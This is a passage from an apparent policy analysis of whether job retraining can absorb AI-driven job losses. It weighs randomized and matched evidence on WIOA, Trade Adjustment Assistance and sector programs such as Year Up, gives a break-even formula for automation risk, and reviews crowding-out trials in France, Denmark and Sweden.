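The reviews' early estimates are fairly close. American trials usually count time from random assignment, so the second year of a trial runs from about six to eighteen months after a six-month course ends. The American effect in that year, 2.8 points, lies between the first-year and second-year averages in the mostly European collection. After that, the American effect shrinks while the European one grows.

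Differences in method probably explain some of the gap between the reviews, but not most of it. Roodman and Massenkoff included only studies that assigned people by lottery, whereas about 70 percent of the estimates in the larger review come from matching and similar techniques. Card and colleagues find the same split within their own data: randomized estimates start higher and decline, while the others start lower and rise. Caseworkers could produce that rise by sending their most promising clients to long courses, because matched estimates would then include gains those clients would have made anyway. However, many of the randomized studies tested job-search assistance, whose effects would not be expected to grow over time. Once Card and colleagues adjust for the kind of program and participant, the two methods differ by less than 1 point.

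Estimates from Germany, Austria and Switzerland are somewhat higher than the rest, but none comes from a lottery that assigned places at random. Participants there are mostly unemployment insurance recipients who must attend to keep their benefits, while the American trials mostly enrolled low-income volunteers. The American figure also averages over everyone offered a place, including those who never attended.

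Americans who lose the lottery for a training place can often enroll at a community college with a Pell Grant, the federal aid for low-income students. The federal government spends about $25 billion a year on these grants, some 50 times what it spends on WIOA vouchers. If many of the losers enroll elsewhere, a trial measures how much better one course is than another, and it will understate the value of training itself.

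*The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), a third review, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, agrees with the American findings. It covers 40 programs for unemployed workers and includes only studies that can credibly identify cause and effect. The programs raised participants' chance of finding a job by 2.6 percentage points on average. Courses that taught technical skills, combined classroom teaching with on-the-job training or involved private firms seemed to do better. For a government planning a large program, a gain of 2 to 3 points is the sensible starting assumption, and 5 points would be a good result.

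### What training vouchers added

*What Works at Scale?*, a study of recent American trials, finds that they mostly tested small programs in big cities, on people who do not represent the population a government would want to serve. The Labor Department's trial of the Workforce Investment Act, which governed federal training from 1998 until WIOA replaced it, avoided these problems by testing the ordinary system in 28 local areas picked at random.

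The trial divided jobseekers into three groups by lottery. One group could use everything the act offered, including money for training. A second could get one-on-one counseling but not training money. The third got only basic help, such as job listings. Comparing the second group with the third measures the effect of counseling, and comparing the first with the second measures the effect of the training money. Jacobs reports that counseling raised employment and earnings, but training did not raise them further.

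Muhlhausen (2017), in *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, took the early results as proof that the main federal programs were largely ineffective. That is a fair judgment of the vouchers, but it leaves out counseling, which is cheaper and quicker than a course. The trial is also a weaker test of training than it looks. Some people in the counseling-only group found training and paid for it by other means, and researchers followed everyone for only about two and a half years, which leaves little time for a long course to raise earnings. Still, wage records from two states point in a similar direction for dislocated workers, who matter most here. They show no gains from training for this group, though they do show gains for low-income adults.

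Some features of the voucher system suggest that gains from retraining will be small. Trainees have to choose a course with hardly any comparable information about results. Jacobs and Canedy find that employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships, work best, but less than 10 percent of WIOA training is paid on-the-job training and about 2 percent is apprenticeship. They also find that 45 percent of all WIOA participants return to the industry they came from. If AI were shrinking that industry, fewer of them could find work that way.

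### Retraining workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for retraining people in response to one identifiable economic shock. It paid for courses, often long ones, and extended unemployment benefits for people who took them. The program stopped taking new workers in 2022. Until then, its most generous benefits usually required retraining. The Century Foundation wanted to relax that rule so that people could choose help with job search instead. Separately from retraining, the program insured part of the wages of some older workers.

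An evaluation published in 2012 found that for two years after their layoffs, participants were less likely to be employed than similar workers who did not take part, and that after four years they still earned slightly less. Lock-in could explain much of this, since people on long courses give up more job search than people on short ones. Differences in workers' expectations could also explain much of it, because workers who expect to find a job next month don't sign up for a year of classes, and a matched comparison cannot control for what people expect.

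Benjamin Hyman found a way around this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). To enter the program, groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether foreign trade had caused their layoffs. Petitions went to investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators approved far more than others. Workers with lenient and strict investigators were therefore alike on average, except that more of those with lenient investigators got into the program. Hyman followed about 300,000 of these workers in Census records.

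Approved workers gave up around $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years, they had still earned about $50,000 more in total than they would have without approval, partly because more of them were working. The effects were strongest in the hardest-hit regions, where approval made workers more likely to change industry or move. But the yearly gain shrank to nothing over the decade, perhaps because workers who weren't approved caught up or because the new skills lost their value.

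The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* cites such newer research, which uses richer data, as evidence that the program benefited the workers it reached. Hyman's design is the more convincing of the two, and the results conflict less than they seem to because the measured effect depends on the period. Trainees showed a loss after two years, a large total gain over the decade, and no effect in the tenth year alone.

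Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff consider the evidence on the program limited but think its approach is worth considering for people who demonstrably lose their jobs to AI. Their reason is as much its income support as its courses, since the program gave people time to recover before losing a job led to something worse.

### How a sector program works

The strongest American results come from programs designed with employers. An organization, often a nonprofit, picks a local industry that has unfilled jobs, is likely to keep growing and pays decently without requiring a four-year degree. Health care, information technology and advanced manufacturing are common choices. The organization then asks employers what they need and lets them help write the course. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* calls this a dual-customer approach because the program has to satisfy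 both employers and students.

Programs next screen applicants. They commonly test for reading and math at a ninth- or tenth-grade level and turn away people they judge unready for regular work, for example because of drug use. Per Scholas and three other well-known programs accept about one applicant in five, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Trainees then learn the occupation and its work habits, such as how to behave in an interview, while a case worker helps with problems that make people drop out. The program then sends graduates to employers it has been in contact with throughout, and it often stays in touch after they start.

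In a randomized trial, these programs screen applicants before the lottery. The comparison group has therefore passed the same tests, and the difference between the groups is the effect of the program rather than of selecting stronger applicants. But a trial doesn't show how the program would affect the four applicants out of five whom it turned away. Laid-off office workers would mostly pass a tenth-grade reading test, so that barrier would matter less for them than for the usual applicants.

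*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the randomized evidence and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training and that the gains lasted. According to J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials of social programs, this finding rests on four evaluations of nine programs. Roodman and Massenkoff's figures put the lifetime gain from sector programs at $60,319 per person, more than four times the figure for ordinary training.

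Katz and colleagues found that graduates of one set of programs earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations and industries. The programs did more to move people from bad jobs to good ones than from no job into work. That is a real benefit to a warehouse worker who becomes an IT technician, but absorbing job losses requires getting people back into work, and an earnings gain several times the usual size does not mean a similarly large employment gain.

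### Four programs and their results

Project QUEST, which began in San Antonio, Texas, in 1992, supports people through community college courses that lead to certificates or degrees, mostly in health care. In a randomized trial with about 400 people, participants earned $5,490, or 20 percent, more than the comparison group in the ninth year. *Not all program effects fade* (Straight Talk on Evidence, 2019) called it the only US training program with such large and lasting effects in a sound trial, but recommended a second trial to confirm that the model would work elsewhere. Later results also showed gains in the tenth and eleventh years, using a looser standard of statistical significance than usual.

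The What Works Clearinghouse, a service of the US Department of Education that grades evidence, however, reported no effect of QUEST on earnings at any date it examined. Brookings objects that the service looked only at years three, five and seven, used a strict significance threshold and averaged QUEST with two other Texas programs modeled on it, but accepts that some of the service's statistical corrections were reasonable. They disagree about how to interpret a small trial whose gains came late and varied from year to year. For a government facing job losses within two or three years, the bigger problem is that the gains took years to appear, which nobody disputes.

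Year Up gives young adults who have finished high school and are not in school six months of training, usually for information technology, and then a six-month paid internship with a company. Its gains arrive sooner than QUEST's, and a randomized trial found that they were still large five years after people entered the lottery, with no sign of fading. No other American youth program had achieved that. Young people who can't get entry-level office jobs because of AI are more like Year Up's students than like the typical dislocated worker, although many of them would have a college degree.

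Per Scholas, which trains people for IT support jobs, is unusual in having produced large gains in two randomized trials. Both trials took place in New York, so part of the program's success may be due to the city's employers. Straight Talk on Evidence argued that a third success at another of the program's sites should convince any remaining skeptic.

One of these trials was part of WorkAdvance, which tested a single model with four providers, each in its own industries. The model combined screening, occupational and soft-skills training, and support that continued after people found a job. Katz and colleagues used this experiment to explain why sector programs work. They point to high-paying target jobs, skills and certificates that other employers recognize, and help overcoming the barriers that keep women and people of color out of better-paid industries. But results differed widely among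 the providers. Per Scholas, which had run this kind of course for years, did best, while one of the other three did not raise earnings.

### Why copies so often fail

The best-known failure came from copying the Center for Employment Training (CET) in San Jose, California. In the 1980s, CET taught job skills in workplace-like settings, kept close ties with local firms, and raised earnings in randomized trials when most programs did not. The Labor Department then paid for copies in other cities. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Roodman and Massenkoff's report describes the replication as a failure at every site. MDRC, which evaluated the copies, had found that many sites never reproduced the San Jose program closely, and that even the faithful ones had no lasting effect on participants overall.

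The results of a second program, the Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA), are harder to judge. VIDA copied Project QUEST in the Rio Grande Valley in Texas. Its students earned more credits, certificates and associate degrees than the comparison group, but three years after the lottery they were not earning significantly more money. Brookings expects gains to follow, since people with such credentials generally earn more. That may be right, and QUEST's gains were also slow to arrive. But the prediction relies on comparing people who finish a degree with people who don't, and the two groups differ in many other ways, which is the problem a lottery avoids.

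According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff argue that the valuable part of a sector program is hard to copy. It can take years to win the trust of local employers and to learn which skills a region will want next. A new program can copy the curriculum and admissions test from a manual, but it has to build its own relationships with hiring managers. Chance probably contributes too. If researchers test dozens of programs and copy the ones with the best results, some of those will have been lucky the first time, and their copies will disappoint even if they are run well.

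Supporters argue that replication works if funding is stable and flexible and new sites stay faithful to the original model, which requires someone to write down what the successful programs do. Richard Hendra, Kelsey Schaberg and Brent Orrell, two of whom also worked on the WorkAdvance study, make this case in a report introduced by AEI's *Expanding economic opportunities through evidence-based sector training*. On this view, CET's copies failed because many of them did not follow the original model. This is plausible but hard to test, since almost any failure can be blamed on poor fidelity afterward. The CET sites that did follow the model also count against it.

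Sector programs move people from low-paid to middle-paid jobs, so they suit clerks and receptionists better than paralegals or analysts, who may already earn more than those jobs pay. Roodman and Massenkoff warn that the programs are not designed for skilled professionals, who might need years of study to recover their old incomes.

Roodman and Massenkoff still think that programs such as Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas could contribute to a crash response to AI job losses. They propose a trial run now, before any emergency, in which a funder would expand one leading program as fast as possible for one group of workers and rigorously measure the results. None of the existing trials has tested such a fast expansion. All three programs had years to build contacts with employers before researchers evaluated the programs.

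## Retraining when AI keeps changing the target jobs

A course pays for itself over years, so its value depends on how long the new job lasts. In the trials behind the average gain of about $1,000 a year, trainees became nursing aides or support technicians, and employers kept hiring for those jobs afterward. An AI system that improves every few months could take over a trainee's new occupation before the extra pay covers the cost of the course.

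### Trainees from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the most hopeful evidence. It uses records of 1.9 million WIOA training spells from 2012 to 2024 to compare trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. After the course, trainees from occupations with high AI exposure earned more than the comparison group, by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. Trainees from low-exposure occupations did well throughout.

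Hyman and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to exposed workers moving into less exposed occupations. Courses that teach skills useful alongside AI also expanded but contributed less.

The version that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in August 2025 used data through 2023 and put the average gain for exposed workers at $1,470 a quarter over the whole period. Trainees who aimed at AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040, or 29 percent less than exposed workers who trained for something more general. Hyman and colleagues now credited the large recent gains to the tight labor market, in which employers short of applicants may have given more weight to a certificate. Gains that depend on a shortage of workers would disappear in a wave of AI layoffs, while gains from changing occupation would last as long as the new occupation kept hiring. Both factors probably contributed,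 because it is easiest to change occupation when employers are desperate for workers.

The August version also classed 25 to 40 percent of occupations as "AI-retrainable", meaning only that trainees from those occupations typically moved into better-paid work with more AI exposure. Legal, computing, and arts and media jobs were the only broad groups that scored above zero on the accompanying index. A paralegal who did well by this measure had moved further into the kind of work that later models might take over.

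### Why the comparison may flatter training

Hyman and colleagues paired each trainee with someone who left the system in the same year and had worked in the same broad occupational group, with a similar level of AI exposure. They then matched the pairs as closely as they could on age, sex, education, location and receipt of benefits. In the August version, trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the program, which makes the comparison more credible.

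However, caseworkers decide who gets a training place. Hyman and colleagues treat these decisions as nearly random, but here too caseworkers may favor their most promising clients. The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, about twelve times the average in randomized trials. The federal trial of WIOA's predecessor also found that paying for training added no benefit beyond counseling.

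The final comparison in the August sample used 108,215 training spells, drawn from the 22 percent with complete occupation codes. It included only people with earnings in all three quarters before and all three quarters after the program, which excluded trainees who never found a job. Relaxing that rule barely changed the earnings result. Even so, an estimate based on people who are back at work is poor evidence of whether retraining can absorb job loss, and three quarters is too short to show whether the new jobs last.

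Co-author Karen Ni says in *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, a Harvard Gazette interview, that people in the sample could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office. Most had low incomes, and she doesn't think the results justify telling everyone to take a course.

### Few moves out of routine work

Jacobs and Canedy reached a gloomier conclusion from about 23 million WIOA records covering 2017 to 2023. They scored each participant from −1 to 1, basing half of the score on the change in pay and half on the change in how much of the person's work consists of routine mental or manual tasks. The median score was 0.01, where zero means no change. Besides the 45 percent who returned to their old industry, 27 percent went back to the same occupation.

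These figures cover everyone in the system, fewer than 5 percent of whom received training. Three-quarters of those who trained earned more afterward. About 39 percent moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 percent to jobs with fewer routine manual ones, compared with roughly 22 percent of people who didn't train. Jacobs and Canedy call this a slight increase. The difference looks larger than that, but motivated people choose training and might have moved anyway.

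In their data, the most common jobs before training were customer service representative and cashier. Afterward, 16 percent of trainees were driving heavy trucks and about 10 percent were registered or practical nurses. This fits what Hyman and colleagues found, since neither truck driving nor nursing is mainly screen work. So WIOA may help the few people it trains change occupation, but not most of its users.

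The two datasets conflict more on timing. Hyman and colleagues' estimates of the gain from training rise after 2020, while in Jacobs and Canedy's data the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 percent in the 2020 program year to 48 percent in 2023. Nearly all of those participants received no training, so the measured gain from training may have grown partly because people who got only job-search help were doing worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because trainees' earnings after the course were also higher in the recent years.

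Of the several limits Jacobs and Canedy name, the most important is that their score measures exposure to older, rule-based automation, not to AI. A cashier who became a junior analyst would count as a success despite moving into a job exposed to AI. They chose this measure because AI had displaced few workers, if any, before 2023. Their result therefore shows how the system handled the previous wave of automation.

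Jacobs and Canedy had occupation codes from both before and after the program for only about 1 percent of records, probably from the better-run local offices. They also had to exclude people who left without finding work, which makes the results look better than they were. Trainees had previously earned about half as much as other participants, so part of their gain may be a return to normal pay after a bad spell. Jacobs and Canedy say they are judging WIOA as it now operates, not retraining in general.

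### How long the new job has to last

Suppose a course raises a worker's pay by g a year, and each year there is a chance d that AI takes over the new job and the gain disappears for good. The chance that the gain survives t years is e^(−dt), and a dollar received in t years is worth e^(−rt) today, where r is the discount rate. Adding up g × e^(−(r+d)t) over all future years gives a present value of g/(r + d), so the risk of automation has the same effect as adding d to the discount rate.

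A course that costs C and yields a gain of g a year repays its cost if g/(r + d) is at least C, where r is the discount rate and d is the yearly risk that the gain ends. So d can be at most g/C − r. The average course in American trials costs $13,000 and yields $1,000 a year. With a discount rate of 3 percent, it repays its cost if the risk is no higher than about 4.7 percent a year, at which the gain lasts 21 years on average. At a risk of 10 percent a year the course is worth $7,700, and at 20 percent it is worth $4,300.

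Even 4.7 percent overstates the room for risk from AI, because the gains in trials fade without AI too. With the same discount rate, the formula gives Roodman and Massenkoff's lifetime gain of $14,146 if a $1,000 gain fades by about 4.1 percent a year. That leaves room for only about 0.6 percentage points of additional risk from AI.

Sector programs have a far higher limit. Year Up raised earnings by roughly $7,000 a year and cost about $28,000 per student, and the companies that took interns paid more than half of that cost. Its limit is 25 − 3, or 22 percent a year. The last column of the table shows how long the gain would have to last if everyone knew when it would end.

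| Course | Cost | Gain per year | Highest yearly risk at which it repays | Years needed if the end date is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average course in US trials | $13,000 | $1,000 | 4.7% | 16.5 |
| Short course (invented figures) | $3,000 | $500 | 13.7% | 6.6 |
| Year Up | $28,000 | $7,000 | 22% | 4.3 |
| Average course, with the recent gain in Hyman and colleagues | $13,000 | $12,000 | 89% | 1.1 |

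The last row shows how much the result depends on the size of the gain. If $3,000 a quarter were right, a course would be worth taking for a job that lasted little more than a year. The short course does better than the average one despite a smaller gain, which is a reason to prefer cheap, brief courses when nobody knows which jobs will survive. Card and colleagues' finding that courses over nine months did no better than shorter ones also supports this preference.

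Year Up's 22 percent gain may not be repeatable now. Year Up and Per Scholas train people mainly for IT work, which AI does well, and they got their results when companies were still hiring beginners. Project QUEST's gain in any one year is smaller, but the health care jobs it trains people for are probably a safer target.

The rule leaves out several factors, some of which would raise the limit and others lower it. One is lock-in, through which trainees in the earlier example lost nearly a month of work on average. If that month pays $3,000, the limit for the average course drops to about 3.4 percent. The rule also leaves out retirement. A worker less than 16 years from retirement would not earn back the cost of the average course even if AI never affected the new job.

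But if AI destroys the old occupation faster than the new one, trainees' advantage over people who didn't train grows. Some skills also outlast the job they were learned for. A nursing student who ends up in another clinical role can still use most of what she learned.

The risk is also unlikely to be steady. It may stay near zero for years and then jump when a new AI model arrives, and everyone who trained for the same occupation would lose the gain from training at once. A government can reduce this danger by spreading trainees over many occupations, but an individual trainee can't. Finally, the rule compares a course's cost with what trainees earn, so the return to society would be lower if trainees took jobs that others would have filled.

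### Care work

The best targets are jobs with many openings, decent pay, a short course and little AI exposure. Hardly any job has all four.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the United States will gain 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, 2.2 million of them in private health care and social assistance. Home health and personal care aides account for 847,300 of the new jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). A company press release in the Washington City Paper puts openings for aides at about 760,500 a year, including replacements for people who leave.

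New aides need only brief training on the job, so a laid-off clerk could start within weeks. But the median pay was $35,800 in May 2025, according to WageDex's *Career Outlook*, which republishes government data. For most office workers, that would be a large pay cut. The high number of openings is also partly a sign that people don't stay, since nearly nine out of ten exist because somebody left.

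Registered nurses earn far more, with a median of $93,600 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest Growing Occupations*. But they need a degree that takes at least two years and must then pass a licensing exam, and the same list shows only 166,100 additional nursing jobs in the decade to 2034.

The mismatch extends well beyond health care. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, estimates that 11 million American workers in declining occupations (range 6 million to 16 million) may have to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. The report estimates that growing jobs mostly pay better than declining ones, so the barrier is often a license and the time it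 takes to get one.

### The trades

Skilled trades pay well without a degree, and AI has raised demand for them. Brookings' *How tech firms should address job concerns and skill development* reports that technology companies need electricians, plumbers and pipefitters to build data centers, and that these workers are scarce in many regions. Some training programs guarantee a job at the end. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes people leaving office jobs for teaching, health care and the trades before they are laid off, though the new paths come with trade-offs.

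But an electrician's apprenticeship typically takes four or five years. Apprentices earn wages from the start, so they count as absorbed on their first day, but contractors can take on only as many as their experienced electricians can supervise. The building boom may also end before today's beginners qualify. Work Shift reports that OpenAI expects its planned data center in Ohio to need 35,000 construction workers but only 2,500 permanent staff. The government projects that construction as a whole will gain about 411,000 jobs by 2035, less than half as many as care aides.

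### Checking what AI produces

Companies that use AI need people to supervise it, and these jobs are the retraining target closest to what displaced professionals already know. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) lists 17 emerging occupations of this kind, in areas such as AI governance and human-AI collaboration.

Their own example shows why there may be few such jobs. In it, software agents each close a company's monthly books at 80 percent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one human reviewer catches the errors of fifty agents. If each agent replaces one bookkeeper, 49 of 50 jobs disappear. The figures are hypothetical, and careful clients might want one reviewer for every five agents. That would still eliminate four in five jobs, unless cheaper bookkeeping led companies to buy much more of it.

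Reviewers also need experience that AI may prevent people from getting. In testimony to a Senate committee, Heck describes secretarial, bookkeeping and customer service positions as gateway jobs that workers without much formal education use to move up to better pay. AI can reduce the number of these jobs. It can also remove the tasks people learn from, so a worker could spend two years in the job and be no more qualified at the end. A retraining course for reviewers would have to replace that practice as well as teach the software.

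All these projections assume an economy that otherwise keeps working normally. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes roughly full employment in the final year of its projections. Its figures show which occupations would grow in that case, but not how many openings would remain if millions of people had lost their incomes and stopped spending.

### If AI does most thinking better, and robots follow

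Retraining moves people from work that machines do well to work that machines do badly. If AI outperforms people at most office tasks, the remaining target jobs are mainly physical or personal. If capable robots then become cheap, many physical jobs could be automated too. Economists disagree about whether people would still find enough paid work.

The best-known argument that there would still be jobs to retrain for is comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce either $100 of legal work or as much tutoring as a person does in two hours. If tutors charge less than $50 an hour, hiring one for two hours costs less than the $100 of legal work given up by using AI to tutor. It is then cheaper to leave tutoring to people, even though AI is twice as fast.

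The argument is sound, but it depends on AI time being scarce. As companies build more data centers, they will run out of uses worth $100 an hour. If the best remaining use of an extra hour of AI were worth $4, nobody would pay a tutor more than $2. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. A minimum wage would then turn very low pay into unemployment.

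Another argument is that some customers want a person. Gupta and Kumar's model gives a rough list of barriers like this that might protect jobs. It lowers an occupation's exposure for tasks that need personal rapport (by 25 percent), legal accountability (30 percent), physical presence (40 percent) or handling of crises and unusual cases (20 percent). The percentages are judgments, not measurements, but the list still helps distinguish a hospice nurse, who meets all four conditions, from a credit analyst, who meets perhaps one.

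Demand for such work could grow if AI made other things cheaper and left families more to spend on care and teaching. But people who have lost their wages can't pay for tutors. In home care, much of the money comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, so the number of jobs depends on how much legislators will fund. Laws that require a licensed person to sign documents also protect fewer jobs than they seem to, because one person can sign many documents.

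Earlier machines created new kinds of work as they destroyed old ones, but they were specialized, and people were better at most of the new tasks. An AI system that learns new tasks about as quickly as people do could take over the new work too. In *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), Anthropic warns that if AI becomes a general substitute for labor across most of the economy, realistic combinations of retraining, job matching and help with moving may not restore full employment. It suggests that governments would then have to consider how fast to let AI spread.

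Robots will probably take longer to spread than software, because somebody has to build, install and maintain each one. Washing and dressing a frail man in a cramped bathroom is also much harder to automate than packing boxes. The length of this delay determines which courses are worth buying. If robots took over care and repair work in ten years, the average course would be worth about $8,600 against a cost of $13,000, while a program with Year Up's results would have paid for itself more than twice over. A government that expected such a delay would have good reason to expand the strongest programs, but it would also have to plan for the trainees' incomes after those ten years.

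## What happens when programs are scaled up

If a course raises employment by two percentage points among 2,000 trainees, 40 more of them have jobs. At the same rate, training 2 million people would put 40,000 more in work, but only if the new trainees got courses as good as the first ones, employers wanted them just as much, and nobody else lost a job to them.

In a city where employers hire 300 IT support workers a year, a program with 30 graduates a year would hardly affect other applicants. If the program grew to 600 graduates, it would train twice as many people as the city hires. Some graduates would take jobs that other applicants would have gotten, some would stay unemployed, and employers could offer lower wages because they would have many qualified applicants. The program would also need about twenty times as many instructors and internships, and it would probably have already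 recruited the best instructors and the most willing employers.

Crowding out is the part of this problem that researchers have measured best, mostly for job-search help.

### Why one person's gain can be another's loss

When a counselor helps someone apply for a job sooner, the employer may hire that person instead of the next applicant. Whether total employment rises depends on how many extra vacancies employers open when applicants become easier to find. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) analyze this with a simple model in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*

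Let θ be the number of vacancies per unit of search effort. A person without counseling finds work at a rate f(θ), which is higher when vacancies are plentiful. Counseling makes a person's search e times as effective, where e is greater than 1, so a counseled person finds work at the rate e × f(θ). Counseling also adds to the total search effort in the area. If employers open enough new vacancies to keep θ constant, people without counseling lose nothing. But in the short run firms have a limited number of managers and machines, so each extra worker is worth less to them. Vacancies then rise by less than search effort, θ falls, and both groups find work more slowly than they would if θ had stayed constant.

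An ordinary trial compares the job-finding rate of treated workers, e × f(θ), with that of untreated workers, f(θ), so it shows a gain however far labor market tightness, θ, has fallen. The model also predicts that crowding out is worst when demand for workers is weak, because the number of jobs then limits hiring and better searching mostly changes who gets them.

### The French trial

In 2007 the French government began paying private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. A caseworker was supposed to see each client every week, look for suitable vacancies, and stay in touch for six months after the client started a job. The full fee was €1,600 to €2,100 per client. An agency earned 25 percent of it for enrolling someone, 40 percent when that person signed a contract for more than six months, and the remaining 35 percent if the person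 was still employed six months later.

Crépon and colleagues used two lotteries to decide who would be offered the program. They sorted 235 areas, each served by one public employment office, into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the first lottery decided which area would offer the program to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of its eligible jobseekers. The second lottery picked the individuals. Researchers could therefore compare people who missed out in a program area with similar people in areas without the program, which a single lottery doesn't allow.

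Eight months later, young people offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than young people in areas without the program. Taken at face value, an offer raised a person's chance of having a stable job by only 0.4 points compared with having no program at all. About a third of those offered a place enrolled, so the effect on each participant was larger. The advantage over people who were not offered a place was also temporary.

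The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. For long fixed-term contracts alone, the loss was smaller and could be due to chance. The model also predicts that people without an offer do worse in areas that offered the program to a larger share, but the trial did not clearly show this. Crépon and colleagues suggest that the trial may have been too small to detect it.

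The pattern of losses fits the model better. They were largest among people searching in weak labor markets, especially in the most depressed areas once the 2008 recession hit. They were also larger in occupations where graduates competed mainly with other graduates. In occupations with a wider mix of applicants, the losses probably fell partly on less educated people outside the trial. Crépon and colleagues conclude that the program added a negligible number of jobs compared with its cost. The result is worrying for job loss from AI, because a fall in demand for office workers would leave many educated people applying for the same few openings.

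### Denmark and Sweden

A Danish program had looked like one of the most successful job-search programs. Between November 2005 and February 2006, two counties gave newly unemployed people born in the first half of any month a two-week search course, frequent caseworker meetings and, after four months, a further program such as training or a subsidized job. People born later in the month got the usual service. Early evaluations found that participants returned to work much faster.

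*Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) added a comparison with Denmark's other counties. After three months, participants were 5.9 percentage points more likely to have left unemployment than they would have been without the program, and nonparticipants in the same two counties were 3.3 points less likely. More than a third of the 9.2-point gap between the two groups therefore came from harm to nonparticipants. After a year, nonparticipants were 1.3 points ahead of similar people in other counties. After two years, they were 0.6 points behind, a small but statistically significant loss.

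The two Danish counties volunteered, so this result relies on the assumption that unemployment there would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the country, as it had in the years before. The crowding out occurred even though Danish unemployment was only about 4.2 percent, so a strong labor market may not prevent it. Earlier researchers had dismissed the problem on the grounds that participants were at most 8 percent of the unemployed, but Gautier and colleagues put the share within the two counties at 25 to 30 percent by the end of the experiment.

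They then used the results to simulate a program covering every unemployed person in Denmark. In the simulation, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point and the country ended up worse off, although a conventional cost-benefit analysis had favored the program. In their model, an extra application can hinder other applications more than it helps fill vacancies.

A larger Swedish trial had more hopeful results. In 2015, Cheung, Egebark and colleagues randomly chose 36 of 72 employment offices and offered about half of the newly unemployed people there extra meetings with a caseworker (*Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, 2019). Within three months, those offered the meetings were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have left unemployment than others at the same offices. People at those offices who weren't offered the meetings were 1.5 percentage points less likely to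 have left than people at offices without the program.

The extra meetings worked because caseworkers pointed people to more vacancies. Participants sent no more applications overall but applied for more of the jobs their caseworkers suggested, so they probably reached suitable employers earlier. Cheung and colleagues also found that nonparticipants got as many meetings as before, with equally experienced caseworkers, so their losses came from competition for jobs rather than from reduced help.

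None of the three trials found an effect on pay. This is only mildly reassuring about training, because people who get job-search help spread out across many occupations, while graduates of a large course go into one.

### The net effect at different scales

The Swedish results show how much an ordinary trial can overstate a program's benefit. Suppose a program offers help to 530 of 1,000 newly unemployed people, about the share in the trial. Compared with having no program, those 530 are 1.8 percentage points more likely to leave unemployment within three months, so 9.5 more of them do. The other 470 are 1.5 points less likely to, so 7 fewer of them do. The net gain is 2.5 people. A researcher who only compared the two groups would see a gap of 3.3 points (3.4 before rounding) and estimate a gain of 17.5 people.

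We can estimate the effect at other scales by assuming that each person's loss from competition is proportional to s, the share of people who get help. People who don't get help then lose 2.83 × s points, which is 1.5 points when s is 0.53. Participants lose the same amount because they also compete with one another, so their net gain is 3.3 − 2.83 × s points.

| People offered help, out of 1,000 | Gain per participant (points) | Extra participants leaving unemployment | Fewer others leaving | Net gain in people | Gain an ordinary trial would suggest |
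|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 530 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 | 33 |

With 100 participants, the program looks excellent and the harm is hard to notice because the loss of 2.5 exits is spread over 900 people. When everyone is enrolled, there are no nonparticipants to harm, but participants mostly compete with each other and gain half a percentage point each. In both cases, the true gain is about a seventh of the estimate from an ordinary trial.

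The assumption of proportional losses is only a simplification, and the French trial found no clear sign of such losses. The net gain in the middle row is also so small that it could be zero or negative. The effect on unemployment depends most on how many vacancies employers add. Cheung and colleagues found signs that employers posted more in the second half of the trial. In their main simulation, offering the program to every newly unemployed person lowers unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points. If employers take time to notice the change and then respond fully, the fall is about 1 point. If the losses also reach people who were already unemployed, unemployment could rise by 0.1 points.

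### Do programs work better or worse in a slump?

Card and colleagues found larger program effects in recessions, which is largely compatible with the evidence that crowding out is worse where jobs are scarce. They warn that the studies they collected measure, at best, how participants fare compared with nonparticipants. When crowding out hurts nonparticipants, that gap widens and the measured effect grows.

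Cheung and colleagues report both measures for the Swedish trial, splitting the offices by whether local unemployment was below or above the middle of the range for Swedish municipalities. The figures are effects, in percentage points, on the chance of leaving unemployment within three months.

| Local unemployment | Participants compared with others at the same office | Participants compared with offices without the program | Others compared with offices without the program |
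|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +2.7 | +2.6 | −0.1 |
| High | +4.3 | +1.3 | −3.0 |

Judged by the second and third columns, the program worked better where unemployment was low, although the first column shows the opposite. If half of the people were treated, about 1.3 more people in every hundred would have left unemployment in the low-unemployment areas, and about 0.9 fewer in the high-unemployment areas.

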